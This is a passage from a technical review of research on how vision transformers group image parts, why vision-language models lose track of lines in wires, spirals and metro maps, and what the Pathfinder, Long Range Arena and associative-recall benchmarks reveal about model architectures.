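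Yang's results suggest that short-range heads matter most as a group. This may help explain why DINOv2-Base's shape score barely changed when Doshi and colleagues turned off nearby attention in one block at a time, since the other blocks still had their local attention. However, the models and tasks differ. An effect that reaches a distant token also doesn't necessarily carry information about which object the token belongs to.

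### Objects first, then comparisons

The long-range step is easier to see when a model has to compare two objects. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned vision transformers to judge whether two small coloured shapes matched in both shape and colour. For each layer, they measured how much attention from an object's patches went to the same object, the other object or the background.

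In CLIP, attention within objects peaked at layer 3 and attention between objects at layer 6. Interventions supported the idea that the model first represents each object and then compares them. The researchers replaced the part of the activations that encodes one object's colour or shape with the corresponding part from another image. This changed the answer as expected in early layers but stopped working reliably from layer 5 onwards, presumably because the model had already used the information.

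In a harder task, the model had to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, for instance whether the objects matched within both pairs. The researchers could reverse the model's judgement of a pair by adding a vector for "same" or "different" to its activations at layer 5, but this did not work reliably in deeper layers.

DINOv2 also had the two stages, and the supervised model loosely followed them. DINO and MAE mixed attention within and between objects throughout the network but scored 95.6% and 98.0% on new drawn images, so the two-stage procedure is not the only one that works.

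Lepori and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models, without further training, on 1,024 realistic computer renderings of pairs of 3D objects on a table in a sunlit room. The objects were sometimes rotated or partly hidden. CLIP was right on 93.9% of the images, and its attention peaked at the same layers as before. DINOv2 still had the two processing stages, though less clearly, but its accuracy was 48.0%, about what guessing would give. Someone looking only at DINOv2's attention would probably have expected it to succeed.

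The renderings are not photographs, and the results on them include accuracy and attention but not the interventions. The models had learned the comparison from drawn shapes, so the test doesn't show that a model without this training compares photographed objects in the same way. Each drawn object covered only one to four patches, so the first stage required little outline-following. But CLIP's continuity heads come before layer 4 and its comparison of objects peaks at layer 6, which fits the idea that continuity heads supply local links for later steps.

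### Tracing whole circuits on photographs

Searching for heads with one chosen property can miss whatever else contributes to a computation. Circuit tracing instead starts from the model's answer and looks for a small set of connections that is enough to produce it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ImageNet photographs. The study paired a photograph of a zebra, for example, with a copy in which an image-editing model had removed the zebra and filled in the background.

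The connections run between attention heads and MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every patch separately. The researchers used activation patching to replace the signal in one connection at a time with the signal from the zebra-free copy, and removed the connection if the model's score for "zebra" barely changed. In a supervised transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect accuracy on a class.

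Żukowska and colleagues also used the circuits to change the model's behaviour. CLIP can misclassify a picture when someone writes a misleading word on it. The researchers traced the connections involved and suppressed the direction associated with the text in those connections' activations. Attacks with large text then succeeded 2.8% of the time instead of 39.1%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing the same number of random connections worked much less well. A computation on natural images can therefore be concentrated in few enough connections to target.

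But a small circuit isn't necessarily the only one that can do the job. The researchers traced each class 20 times with different photographs. The overlap between circuits, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit, was between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections each would therefore share between 75 and 89. Of the connections, 34.5% appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy, where several partly different circuits can do the same job. Using more photographs made the circuits more consistent, so some of the variation also came from the sample.

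Other methods also give mixed evidence on how localised computation is. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits each patch's activation into its average at that position across images and a remainder that depends on the image's content. On ImageNet photographs, some heads mainly matched content with content, others position with position, and others content with position. Following an outline seems to require the last kind, because a line that leaves a patch on the right should continue in the patch to the right. DINOv2 used more of its attention for such combinations than a supervised model did, and preserved the image's two-dimensional layout deeper into the network. This may be why its continuity heads extend to later layers.

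In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) approximated CLIP's MLPs with a simpler model whose output is a sum of contributions from different layers. Keeping only the four largest of the 12 contributions to the final representation recovered the original accuracy. But MLPs don't move information between patches, so this result gives little evidence about where integration happens.

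Connections from attention heads, which move information between patches, were the least stable part of Żukowska's circuits in both models, and most of them appeared in fewer than half of the runs. If grouping is similarly redundant, the top five continuity heads may be only one of several sets that can follow outlines, and removing them could have little effect even if the model relies on following outlines. Żukowska and colleagues traced how models name objects, not how they group parts. To trace grouping, one could pair each photograph with a copy that interrupts the object's outline but leaves the object recognisable.

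## Line tracing inside vision-language models

Researchers can simply ask a vision-language model to follow a line and report where it leads. The model's vision encoder, usually a vision transformer like those in the last two sections, turns the image into patch tokens, and its language model processes these tokens together with the words of the question. Both parts were trained mostly on natural images and text, so drawn lines are a synthetic test of a large model, and we can check whether failures on them predict failures on real cables and maps.

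### Following one wire among several

In tests run in April and May 2025, Berman and Deng (*VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, 2025) showed models a drawn circuit board surrounded by 4 to 10 components and asked which component the wire from a numbered port leads to. Random guessing is right about 14% of the time. When all the wires had the same colour, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 27% of 125 questions correctly. A human evaluator scored 99.5% on the standard version, in which each wire has one of five colours.

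Almost every model did better when each wire had its own colour, because a model can then match the colours at the two ends without following the wire. Berman and Deng estimated that, on single-colour wires, each extra crossing cut the odds of a correct answer by about 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51% for o4-mini and 61% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With unique colours, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. We would expect this pattern from models that trace lines badly. Answers also got worse as the straight-line distance between the component and the port increased, which could equally come from guessing a nearby component. Berman and Deng leave open whether these three models trace inaccurately or use better shortcuts.

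In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the task easier by removing the crossings, but kept all the wires one colour. They placed coloured dots along each wire and asked models to list the dots in order, then name the component. An answer counted only if the whole list was right. On 354 wires, Gemini3-Flash scored 76.7%, GPT-5.4 51.8% and Claude Sonnet-4.5 12.5%. All three models were available by April 2026. The newest model in the study, Kimi-K3, whose technical report appeared in July 2026, scored about 60%. Models released since then may do better.

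Depending on the model, 40% to 54% of errors were jumps to an adjacent wire, in which the list starts correctly and then continues with that wire's dots. In another 19% to 41%, the list was wrong from the first dot. Some of those errors may come from finding the wrong port rather than losing the line.

### Winding the line more tightly

To control how close the competing line is, Hong and colleagues drew a single black spiral with eight dots of different colours, starting at a marked point. They kept the line's length and the number of dots fixed and wound the spiral more tightly, from 1.4–1.8 turns at low density to 2.2–2.7 at high density. These are the shares of fully correct lists in 2026, with the models answering without extended reasoning:

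| | Low density | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Gemini3-Flash | 96.0% | 91.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 69.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 50.3% | 8.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 87.0% | 13.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.3% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Sonnet-4.5 | 43.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The number of steps can't explain the drop, because every spiral has eight dots. Image resolution doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Doubling it raised Kimi-K3's high-density score to 16.0% and changed the other models' scores by 3 points or less. The ten human participants had up to 20 seconds per picture and took 11.3 seconds on average at high density.

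The position of the errors suggests that several models may not be tracing the line at all. At moderate density, Qwen3-VL-235B got the first four dots right in 67.3% of its answers but the first five in only 15.3%. GLM-4.6V fell from 69.0% to 17.0% at the same dot, and Sonnet-4.5 from 18.7% to zero. These models made few further errors after the fifth dot. If they were tracing the line and had a steady risk of losing it, their errors would have been spread more evenly.

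Always going to the nearest dot not yet listed would produce this pattern. A spiral of two turns has four dots per turn, 90 degrees apart. If the gap between turns is *d*, the fourth dot is at least 0.75*d* from the centre and the fifth at least *d*, so they are at least √(0.75² + 1²)*d* = 1.25*d* apart. The eighth dot lies directly outwards from the fourth, only *d* away, so a model using this strategy goes wrong by the fifth dot. On looser spirals the neighbouring turn is farther away, and the same strategy can get the whole list right.

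Hong and colleagues found many such outward jumps. In Qwen3-VL-235B, they account for about 68 of the 86 errors per 100 moderate spirals. The researchers interpret the jumps as a failure to stay on the selected path, but a model that picks dots by proximity never selects a path. Gemini3-Flash made hardly any outward jumps, even at high density, so proximity doesn't explain its errors.

### Crossings and distracting lines

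Many real diagrams have line crossings, and *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) tested their effect separately from that of nearby lines. Each image showed a single winding line with a coloured shape at each corner, and models had to list the shapes in order along the line. In results from April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro got the whole order right on 82.3% of 6,192 images, GPT-5.4 on 78.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 12.8% and Qwen3-VL 32B on 8.2%.

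Accuracy fell most steeply with the number of times the line crossed itself. Up to the first crossing, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the order right 98.5% of the time, about the same as on equally long stretches of lines that never cross themselves. Accuracy dropped sharply at the crossing. Weaker models did worse even before the crossing, and often kept getting the order wrong after it.

Extra lines near the path did less damage than crossings, although the damage accumulated as the path passed more of them. This seems to conflict with the spiral results, probably because the damage depends on how easily a model can mistake another line for the right one. The extra lines were grey spurs that the prompt told the models to ignore, while the competing turn in the spiral looks just like the correct one and has dots of its own.

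GPT-5.4's score also varies widely with the type of drawing, from 78.2% on winding lines to 51.8% on wires and 20.3% on tight spirals. We therefore need to specify the type of line before asking whether the ability to trace drawn lines predicts performance on maps.

### Reading the current dot and the next

Hong and colleagues studied Qwen3-VL-8B, whose internal activations they could read, to find out where in a model the problem starts. The model's accuracy was 100% on a single straight line with four coloured dots, 98% when they added a parallel line with its own dots on one side, and 28% when they added another on the other side.

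They trained two kinds of linear probe on the activations of the patches around each dot. One predicts the colour of the current dot, and the other predicts the colour of the next dot along the queried line. Chance accuracy for the next-dot probe is about 14%. As a control, they tested images with the dots of both parallel lines in place but the connecting lines removed. The probe scores below come from block 24 of the vision encoder (blocks 0 to 26), where the next-dot probe did best.

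| Image | Correct answers | Current-dot probe | Next-dot probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 100% | 100% | 57.0% |
| One parallel line added | 98% | 100% | 48.4% |
| Two parallel lines added | 28% | 100% | 36.6% |
| Dots of the parallel lines, without the lines | 99% | 100% | 46.6% |

At the first layer of the language model, the next-dot probe was right 41.1% of the time with no parallel lines, 34.0% with one and 25.3% with two. The researchers conclude that information about how the path continues already weakens in the vision encoder, while information about the current dot remains.

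About half of the decline in the next-dot probe's score has little to do with the model losing the line. In the control, loose dots alone lowered the score from 57.0% to 46.6%, yet the model still answered almost perfectly. Only the remaining 10 points of the decline depend on the lines that connect the dots. Hong and colleagues say that the extra colours may interfere with the probe.

The probe may also be detecting which colours are nearby, but not which one comes next. Suppose it detects the colours of all neighbouring dots and picks one at random. On a single line, the first dot has one neighbour and the second and third have two each, so the probe would be right (1 + ½ + ½) / 3 = 67% of the time. With a line on each side, the first dot has three neighbours and the others have four, so its accuracy would fall to (⅓ + ¼ + ¼) / 3 = 28%. The measured decline is smaller, but accuracy would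 fall in this way even if the encoder never represented a path.

The next-dot probe also can't explain all of the model's wrong answers. With two parallel lines, Qwen3-VL-8B named the wrong first dot in 36% of its answers. These errors made up about half of its failures, and they happened before the model had to find any next dot.

The replication with InternVL3.5-8B gives stronger evidence that the model loses the line. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 87% and then 33%, but with two parallel lines it still named the correct first dot 94% of the time, and most of its failures came later in the list. The next-dot probe again performed worse, while the current-dot probe still performed well.

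### When the neighbouring line looks similar

In a second set of images, Hong and colleagues kept two nearby lines and varied how much they resembled the queried one. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.7% when the lines ran parallel and had the same colours at their second and third dots, 95.2% when only the colours differed, 94.7% when only the angles differed, and 99.7% when both differed. InternVL3.5-8B scored 50.5%, 80.5%, 65.5% and 86.8% in the same four conditions.

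They compared these scores with two internal measures, both taken at the second dot of the queried line. The attention margin is the attention from this dot to the correct third dot, minus the average attention to the second dots of the two neighbouring lines. If the correct dot gets 0.06 and the other two get 0.02 and 0.04, the margin is 0.03. The similarity margin uses cosine similarity (how closely two activation vectors align in direction) instead of attention, and subtracts the larger of the two competing values rather than the average. A positive margin means the model's attention or activations favour the true continuation.

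Both margins were lowest when the lines were most alike, which matches the accuracies, and InternVL3.5-8B showed the same trend. But when the lines share colours, the competing second dots have the same colour as the current dot, while the correct third dot has a different colour. Two dots of the same colour presumably have similar activations whether or not the model has confused their lines. Comparing parallel lines with lines at different angles avoids this problem, because the lines share colours in both cases.

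The same-object signal in vision encoders may not help much with line tracing, because it seems to depend partly on an object's class, and two identical black lines belong to the same class.

The probes and margins are only correlational. The researchers also ran an intervention on the image itself. When they masked the competing dot on a nearby line, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the most similar lines rose from 76.5% to 90.0%, while masking a random empty spot changed nothing. The competing dot therefore does cause errors, but the experiment can't show which layer or connection is responsible. (Masking a dot on the queried line reduced accuracy to 2%, but the model then had to name a colour it couldn't see.)

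In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) changed the strength of individual learned features in Gemma-3-4B and observed how its output changed, but they didn't study line tracing. To study it, researchers could use activation patching, copying activations from an image of the queried line alone into the model's run on an image with two parallel lines. If accuracy recovered, the encoder would be a likely source of the failure; otherwise, the language model would be more likely.

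### Larger models, longer reasoning and instructions

If the vision encoder limits line tracing, a larger one might help. Hong and colleagues found little difference in next-dot probe accuracy between encoders of 302 and 411 million parameters in the Qwen3-VL family, or between encoders of 151 and 545 million in Gemma 4. Qwen3-VL models from 2 to 235 billion parameters also improved only modestly on the spirals, but nearly all of that growth is in the language model. The 8-billion and 235-billion versions have vision encoders with the same number of layers and the same width. These results therefore provide little evidence about how a much larger encoder, or one trained on more line drawings, would perform.

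Letting the models reason before answering helped some a lot. It raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on tight spirals by 55.5 percentage points. Its reasoning averaged 501 tokens on loose spirals and 3,443 on tight ones. Most other models gained little, and Sonnet-4.5 still got none of the tight spirals right.

The models' written reasoning also changed. On loose spirals, they typically described going from one dot to the next. On tight ones, they more often sorted the dots into inner and outer rings, or estimated coordinates and ordered the dots by angle or distance from the centre. This evidence calls for caution because the researchers counted keywords, and three of the models provided only summaries of their reasoning. Still, if GPT-5.4 succeeds by reconstructing the spiral from coordinates, it can do the task without the kind of tracing that Pathfinder isolates. A high score from a reasoning model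 is therefore weak evidence that its vision encoder has connected the line.

Petrova and colleagues found another drawback of reasoning. On 480 difficult images, GPT-5.4 Pro, which reasons at length, got 57.5% right, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.4. But it returned an answer on only 60.4% of the images. Of those answers, 95.2% were correct, probably in part because the model answered less often as the paths got harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse at a setting that used more than twice as many reasoning tokens as its low setting.

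Instructions made less difference. Hong and colleagues gave reasoning models a written procedure that told them to follow the visible line and ignore dots that were merely close. On tight spirals, GPT-5.4 scored 71.0% with the procedure and 72.5% without it, while Gemini3-Flash scored 61.5% with it and 68.0% without it. Kimi-K3 improved from 19.5% to 29.0% with the procedure, and it also improved on the looser spirals. When asked to write their own instructions, the models mostly described the right procedure, but following it did not consistently improve their scores.

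### Tangled cables and metro maps

The same study tested whether these failures also occur on more realistic images. The first set comes from HANDLOOM, a robotics research dataset of tangled-cable images. The researchers placed 30 coloured dots along the target cable in each of 24 images and asked reasoning models to list them in order. The models often began correctly and got worse as the list went on. In several stretches away from any crossing, they listed a few correct dots and then continued along a neighbouring piece of cable.

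This resembles the jumps between drawn wires, but we can't tell from the examples how common such jumps are. The researchers picked out stretches in which at least three colours in a row matched the true order, then looked at where the answer went next. Few stretches from Qwen3-VL-235B met this criterion, and Kimi-K3 reached its token limit without answering.

They also measured attention on the cables in a variant of Qwen3-VL-8B. Attention from a dot often went to nearby pieces of cable instead of clearly favouring the true next dot. However, they compared the true next dot with the three competitors that received the most attention in each layer. This choice lowers the true dot's margin even if attention is random, so the result is weaker evidence than the one from straight lines, where the competing dots were fixed in advance.

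The metro maps allow a better comparison because all six models have scores on them. The set has 50 questions on 20 images, some cropped from real transit maps and others drawn in the same style. Each question gives a line's colour and a starting station, and the model must list the stations in order. The table compares the results with those on drawn lines. The models used reasoning for the spirals and maps. The wire scores for Kimi-K3, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.6V are calculated from the reported error counts.

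| Model (2026 tests) | Wires without crossings | Moderate spirals | Metro maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini3-Flash | 76.7% | 97.5% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.8% | 95.0% | 58% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.5% | 67.0% | 56% |
| Sonnet-4.5 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 28.4% | 14.5% | 18% |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.6% | 12.5% | 12% |

The same three models lead in every column. The rank correlation between spirals and maps is 0.83, but with only six models, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. More capable models would also tend to do better at both tasks even if the tasks share no mechanism.

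The scores transfer less well than the ranking. Gemini3-Flash and GPT-5.4 got nearly all the moderate spirals right but missed about 40% of the map questions, possibly because the maps have crossings, shared stretches of track and dense labels. Sonnet-4.5 was the worst model on both kinds of drawn line, yet it scored higher than two others on the maps. Metro lines usually differ in colour, and a model may have learned the order of stations on a real Los Angeles line from its training data, so it can answer some questions without tracing.

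The errors on the maps look like those on the drawn wires. On one synthetic map, all six models failed, and three of them inserted the same nearby station that wasn't on the line. This supports the prediction that nearby alternatives also cause errors in realistic diagrams. To measure how much of the failure comes from tracing, researchers could redraw the maps with all lines in the same colour and with invented station names. They could then check whether the models that jump most often between drawn wires also jump most often between metro lines.

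## Pathfinder as a sequence benchmark and as a guide to language models

Vision-language models receive a drawn line as an image. Researchers have also fed Pathfinder images one pixel at a time to sequence models, the broader family that includes language models. They wanted to know which designs can connect distant positions in a long input, partly to find better designs for text. We can check whether Pathfinder predicts performance on language by comparing how these designs rank on Pathfinder and on language.

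### From an image to a string of pixels

*Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) combines six tasks with inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Four use, respectively, nested arithmetic, movie reviews, pairs of scientific papers and small photographs. The other two are Pathfinder, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and Path-X, a 128-by-128 version. The model reads each image row by row as a sequence of 1,024 or 16,384 pixels. Tay and colleagues ruled out pretraining and any convolutional layers that would process the image first.

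Flattening the image changes which pixels are far apart. A pixel's right-hand neighbour comes next in the sequence, but the pixel directly below it comes 32 positions later in Pathfinder and 128 later in Path-X. The two ends of a Pathfinder row are 31 positions apart, closer than two touching pixels in a column. A model trained from scratch has to learn this layout from yes-or-no labels while also learning to follow curves.

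The standard Transformer scored 71.4% on Pathfinder, where guessing gives 50%. Models with more efficient variants of attention scored between 66.6% and 77.1%. On Path-X, every model stayed at chance.

Tay and colleagues measured the average distance over which a trained Transformer's heads attended, and took the high values on all the tasks as evidence that the tasks require long-range integration. This evidence is weak for Pathfinder, since a head that attends only to the pixel directly above spans 32 positions in the sequence. The model also got more than a quarter of the images wrong.

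### How S4 carries information forward

Two years later, Gu and colleagues' S4 scored 94.2% on Pathfinder and 96.4% on Path-X. S4 is a state space model, which replaces attention with a simple recurrence. For an input *u*, a state *x* and an output *y*, each step computes

*x*ₙ = *A* *x*ₙ₋₁ + *B* *u*ₙ

*y*ₙ = *C* *x*ₙ

Because the recurrence is linear, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, where the input from *k* steps ago has weight *K*ₖ = *C* *A*ᵏ *B*. An S4 layer is therefore equivalent to a convolution with a kernel as long as the sequence.

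The layer's range depends on how quickly *A*ᵏ shrinks. Suppose the state is a single number. If *A* = 0.9, the pixel directly above, 32 steps back, keeps only 0.9³² ≈ 3% of its original weight. If *A* = 0.999, it keeps 97%, and the first pixel of a Pathfinder image still has 36% of its weight when the layer reaches the last pixel. Over the longer Path-X sequence, the first pixel keeps practically none of its weight with *A* = 0.999, but 19% with *A* = 0.9999. S4 uses a matrix for *A* and starts training from values chosen to make this decay slow.

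Although S4 is recurrent, it doesn't perform serial spread along the curve. Its state moves through the pixels in reading order, whichever way the curve runs, and the weights *K*ₖ are the same for every image. It integrates information more like a stack of very wide convolutions than like the hGRU.

Many researchers concluded from these scores that Transformers are poor at long-range integration, and cited the scores as a reason to develop new designs. But Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) pointed out in *Never Train from Scratch* that this conclusion was hard to reconcile with how well pretrained Transformers summarise texts, complete code and predict how proteins fold.

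### Pretraining on the task's own images

Amos and colleagues suspected that training from scratch caused the difference. They first trained each model to fill in missing pixels, using only the task's own training images, and then trained it on the labels. For the visual tasks they usually hid half the pixels, which gives a model about 512 pixels to predict in each Pathfinder image, compared with a single yes-or-no label. To predict a hidden pixel well, a model has to learn that the pixel 32 positions back is a neighbour and that dashes tend to continue.

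| Model | Pretraining | Pathfinder | Path-X | PathX-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original size | None | 71.4% | Chance | |
| Transformer, original size | Task images | 88.5% | 88.1% | |
| Larger rotary Transformer | None | 76.6% | 84.7% | Too costly |
| Larger rotary Transformer | Task images | 94.2% | 93.0% | Too costly |
| S4 | None | 94.2% | 96.4% | 67.8% |
| S4 | Task images | 94.9% | 96.9% | 87.1% |
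| Pythia-70M design | None | 74.3% | Too costly | Too costly |
| Pythia-70M | Text | 80.1% | Too costly | Too costly |

(Rotary embeddings encode position in a way that makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. PathX-256 has 65,536 pixels.)

Pretraining closed nearly all of the gap between the Transformer and S4 on the two shorter tasks. Extra compute alone doesn't explain the improvement, since Amos and colleagues also found large gains when training with and without pretraining used the same amount of compute.

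The larger Transformer had already reached 84.7% on Path-X without pretraining, so the original failure on Path-X was not good evidence against attention. To save memory, this model split the sequence into four blocks of 4,096 pixels, and each block attended only to itself and its neighbours. It still did better on Path-X than on Pathfinder, as S4 did. A longer sequence therefore doesn't always make the task harder, perhaps because neighbouring curves are harder to tell apart in Pathfinder's 32 by 32 pixel images.

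On PathX-256 there is no comparison between the designs, because Amos and colleagues found it computationally infeasible to run the Transformers.

Pretraining also made S4's special design less important. On four of the tasks, including Path-X, a much simpler recurrence averaged 77% when trained from scratch, compared with 83% for S4. After pretraining, the averages were 83.4% and 84.5%. The weights that S4 learned by pretraining on Path-X peaked at multiples of 128 positions, the width of the image. So part of the apparent long-range integration in the sequence connects each pixel to those directly above and below it in the image.

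Pythia-70M is a small language model trained on text. Starting from its trained weights instead of random ones raised accuracy on Pathfinder by 5.7 points, compared with 17.5 points for the rotary Transformer pretrained on Pathfinder images. The gain from text was much larger on the small photographs (14.9 points) and the movie reviews (14.1 points). Training on text evidently helps with curves, but it doesn't necessarily teach the model a procedure for linking distant items. The trained weights may simply be easier to fine-tune than random ones, and fine-tuning changed all of them.

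### How local the tasks are

In *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) got similar results without a separate pretraining phase. For Pathfinder, they trained on the easy and intermediate images as well as the hard ones, for the same number of steps. This raised a rotary Transformer's accuracy from 67.1% to 96.3%. A network with unrestricted long convolutions reached 97.3% and S4 reached 93.6%, so the ranking of the designs depended on the training data.

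Their main criticism is that most of the benchmark doesn't require long-range integration. To test this, they trained convolutional networks with small kernels, and therefore small receptive fields. MEGA, which combines attention with a decaying average over the sequence, was the best published model at the time.

| Kernel width | Photographs | Pathfinder | Movie reviews | Paper pairs | Arithmetic |
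|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.6% | 51.8% | 89.0% | 90.3% | 45.2% |
| 11 | 64.5% | 51.6% | 90.6% | 90.4% | 50.6% |
| 31 | 79.8% | 51.2% | 89.3% | 89.5% | 52.9% |
| 61 | 83.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% | 89.0% | 52.7% |
| MEGA, for comparison | 90.4% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 63.1% |

The text tasks hardly need distant information. A kernel of width 5 reaches two characters to each side, so a network with four such layers reaches eight, or about three words in total. This network comes within 1.5 points of MEGA on movie reviews thousands of characters long.

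The criticism of locality applies strongly to the text tasks but only weakly to Pathfinder. A kernel of width 61 reaches 30 pixels each way, so six layers reach 180 pixels. With 32 pixels to a row, that is 5.6 rows up and down, or about a third of the image. Even with this reach, the network scored 24 points below MEGA, and smaller kernels did no better than guessing. Miralles-González and colleagues themselves recommend Pathfinder as a model for better benchmarks.

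The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Even the widest kernel falls two positions short of the pixel directly above, so the network needs two layers to relate vertical neighbours, or three with a kernel of width 31. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from flattening the image rather than the length of the curve. Each filter in the Pathfinder network also took input from only 4 of its 128 channels, whereas the filters in the other tasks used all channels. A test with small two-dimensional kernels would separate the effect of distance in the image from that of distance in the sequence.

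The arithmetic task has a different weakness. A model that uses only the outermost operation and gives that operation's most common answer is right about 36% of the time, almost exactly the original Transformer's score.

### Associative recall in real text

Another synthetic task, associative recall, was a much better predictor of which designs would struggle with language. In associative recall, a model uses part of an earlier passage to retrieve the rest. For example, if "Tim Rice" appeared earlier in a text, a model that reaches "Tim" again can use the earlier mention to predict "Rice".

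In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some used attention, and the others used long convolutions, mostly combined with gating, which multiplies signals together. They compared the models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). The gated convolution models had perplexities up to 2.1 points higher than the attention models.

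To see where the gap came from, they singled out tokens that complete a pair of words seen earlier in the same text but rarely in training. These tokens made up only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. That share ranged from about 40% for convolutions without gating to 100% for several of the gated designs. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated convolution with 1.4 billion.

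Synthetic recall tasks did not predict this at first. In the usual version, which used fewer than 50 different tokens, the model saw a list of pairs and had to complete one pair at the end. Gated convolutions solved it perfectly. Arora and colleagues compared this version with the errors models made on real text and revised the task accordingly. In their version, multi-query associative recall, a model reads a list such as A 4, B 3, C 6 and must then give the values for several letters in any order, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. On lists of 64 to 512 tokens, attention models with 64 numbers per token solved the new task at every length. Gated convolutions scored above 90% only when they had at least as many numbers per token as the list had tokens.

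They then tested whether recall was really the cause by adding attention to three layers of a convolutional language model, for selected tokens only. These are the perplexities for models with about 360 million parameters:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention throughout | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Gated convolution | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| With attention for random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
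| With attention for repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| With attention for all tokens | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

Using attention only for repeated tokens removed most of the gap, while using it for random tokens didn't help. The comparison was less conclusive in smaller models, where random attention also improved recall considerably. Still, this is much stronger evidence than a similar ranking of designs on two tasks, because improving the ability that the synthetic task measures also improved the language model.

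### Predicting language-model quality from six small tasks

In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a suite of six tasks called MAD. Three are versions of recall. The others are copying selected tokens, compressing a sequence into one token, and memorising fixed pairs during training. Poli and colleagues tested 21 small designs on the suite and trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

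Among designs based on Hyena, a gated convolution, those with higher average accuracy on MAD had lower perplexity at every computing budget, and the relationship was roughly linear. It also held across different families of designs, but with more noise. Accuracy on the memorisation task alone did not predict perplexity, possibly because all the designs did about equally well on it.

The linear relationship is based on few designs, though. The Hyena analysis covers a base design and a handful of successive improvements, which Poli and colleagues had chosen because they raised the MAD score. A second analysis compared Mamba, another recurrent design, with a single hybrid version of it, and two points can't show whether a relationship is linear. MAD therefore seems useful for improving a given design, but less reliable for choosing between very different ones.

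Rankings also depended on how the text was split. When Poli and colleagues trained models on single bytes instead of pieces of words, the Transformers fell behind both Hyena and Mamba. All the text tasks in Long Range Arena use single bytes, which may partly explain why Transformers score low on it.

### Linear and hybrid models since 2025

Most recent alternatives to attention are forms of linear attention. Instead of storing every earlier key *k* and value *v*, the model adds their products to a table *S* of fixed size and reads the table with a query *q*:

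*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

*o*ₜ = *S*ₜᵀ*q*ₜ

If the model stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 10 under (0, 1), the query (1, 0) returns 5. If the second key is instead (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11. The more pairs the model stores, the harder it is to keep their keys from overlapping. Newer versions reduce the problem by letting old entries fade or by correcting them.

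Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found that recall is still linear attention's weak point. They compared four modern versions of it with ordinary attention in models of about 340 million parameters. The linear models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 higher on recall tokens, while the difference on all other tokens was between −0.02 and 0.04.

Capacity didn't seem to be the main limit on recall. In small models, the number of pairs a layer could recall grew in proportion to the size of its table, which predicted that a layer of the size used in the language models could hold about 3,600 pairs. Single layers of two linear designs, trained directly on 4,096 pairs, recalled 3,442 and 3,018. Ordinary language training taught a comparable attention model to copy from context, but didn't reliably teach a linear one to do so. Repeating sentences within the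 training text and giving more weight to tokens that depend on distant context closed the gap in loss on distant recall tokens, but made language modelling slightly worse overall.

Transformers had likewise failed on Path-X largely because of how they were trained, although researchers attributed the failure to their design. So the synthetic task correctly predicted which ability linear models would lack and how much they could learn to store, but not how much of that capacity they would use after ordinary training.

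Average benchmark scores can also hide weak recall in larger models. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens. The best linear models matched or beat Transformers on the average of 13 standard benchmarks, but every linear model did worse than Transformers of the same size at finding a birth year in about 500 tokens of text. The linear models had trained on inputs at least as long and for more steps, so a training disadvantage is unlikely to explain the gap.

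The study also reports another case in which a result from small synthetic tasks held in larger language models. Adding Canon layers, which mix each token with the three before it, had improved performance on such tasks in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. The benefit was generally not visible in language models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, but it appeared in all eight matched pairs of Transformers trained on one or two trillion tokens.

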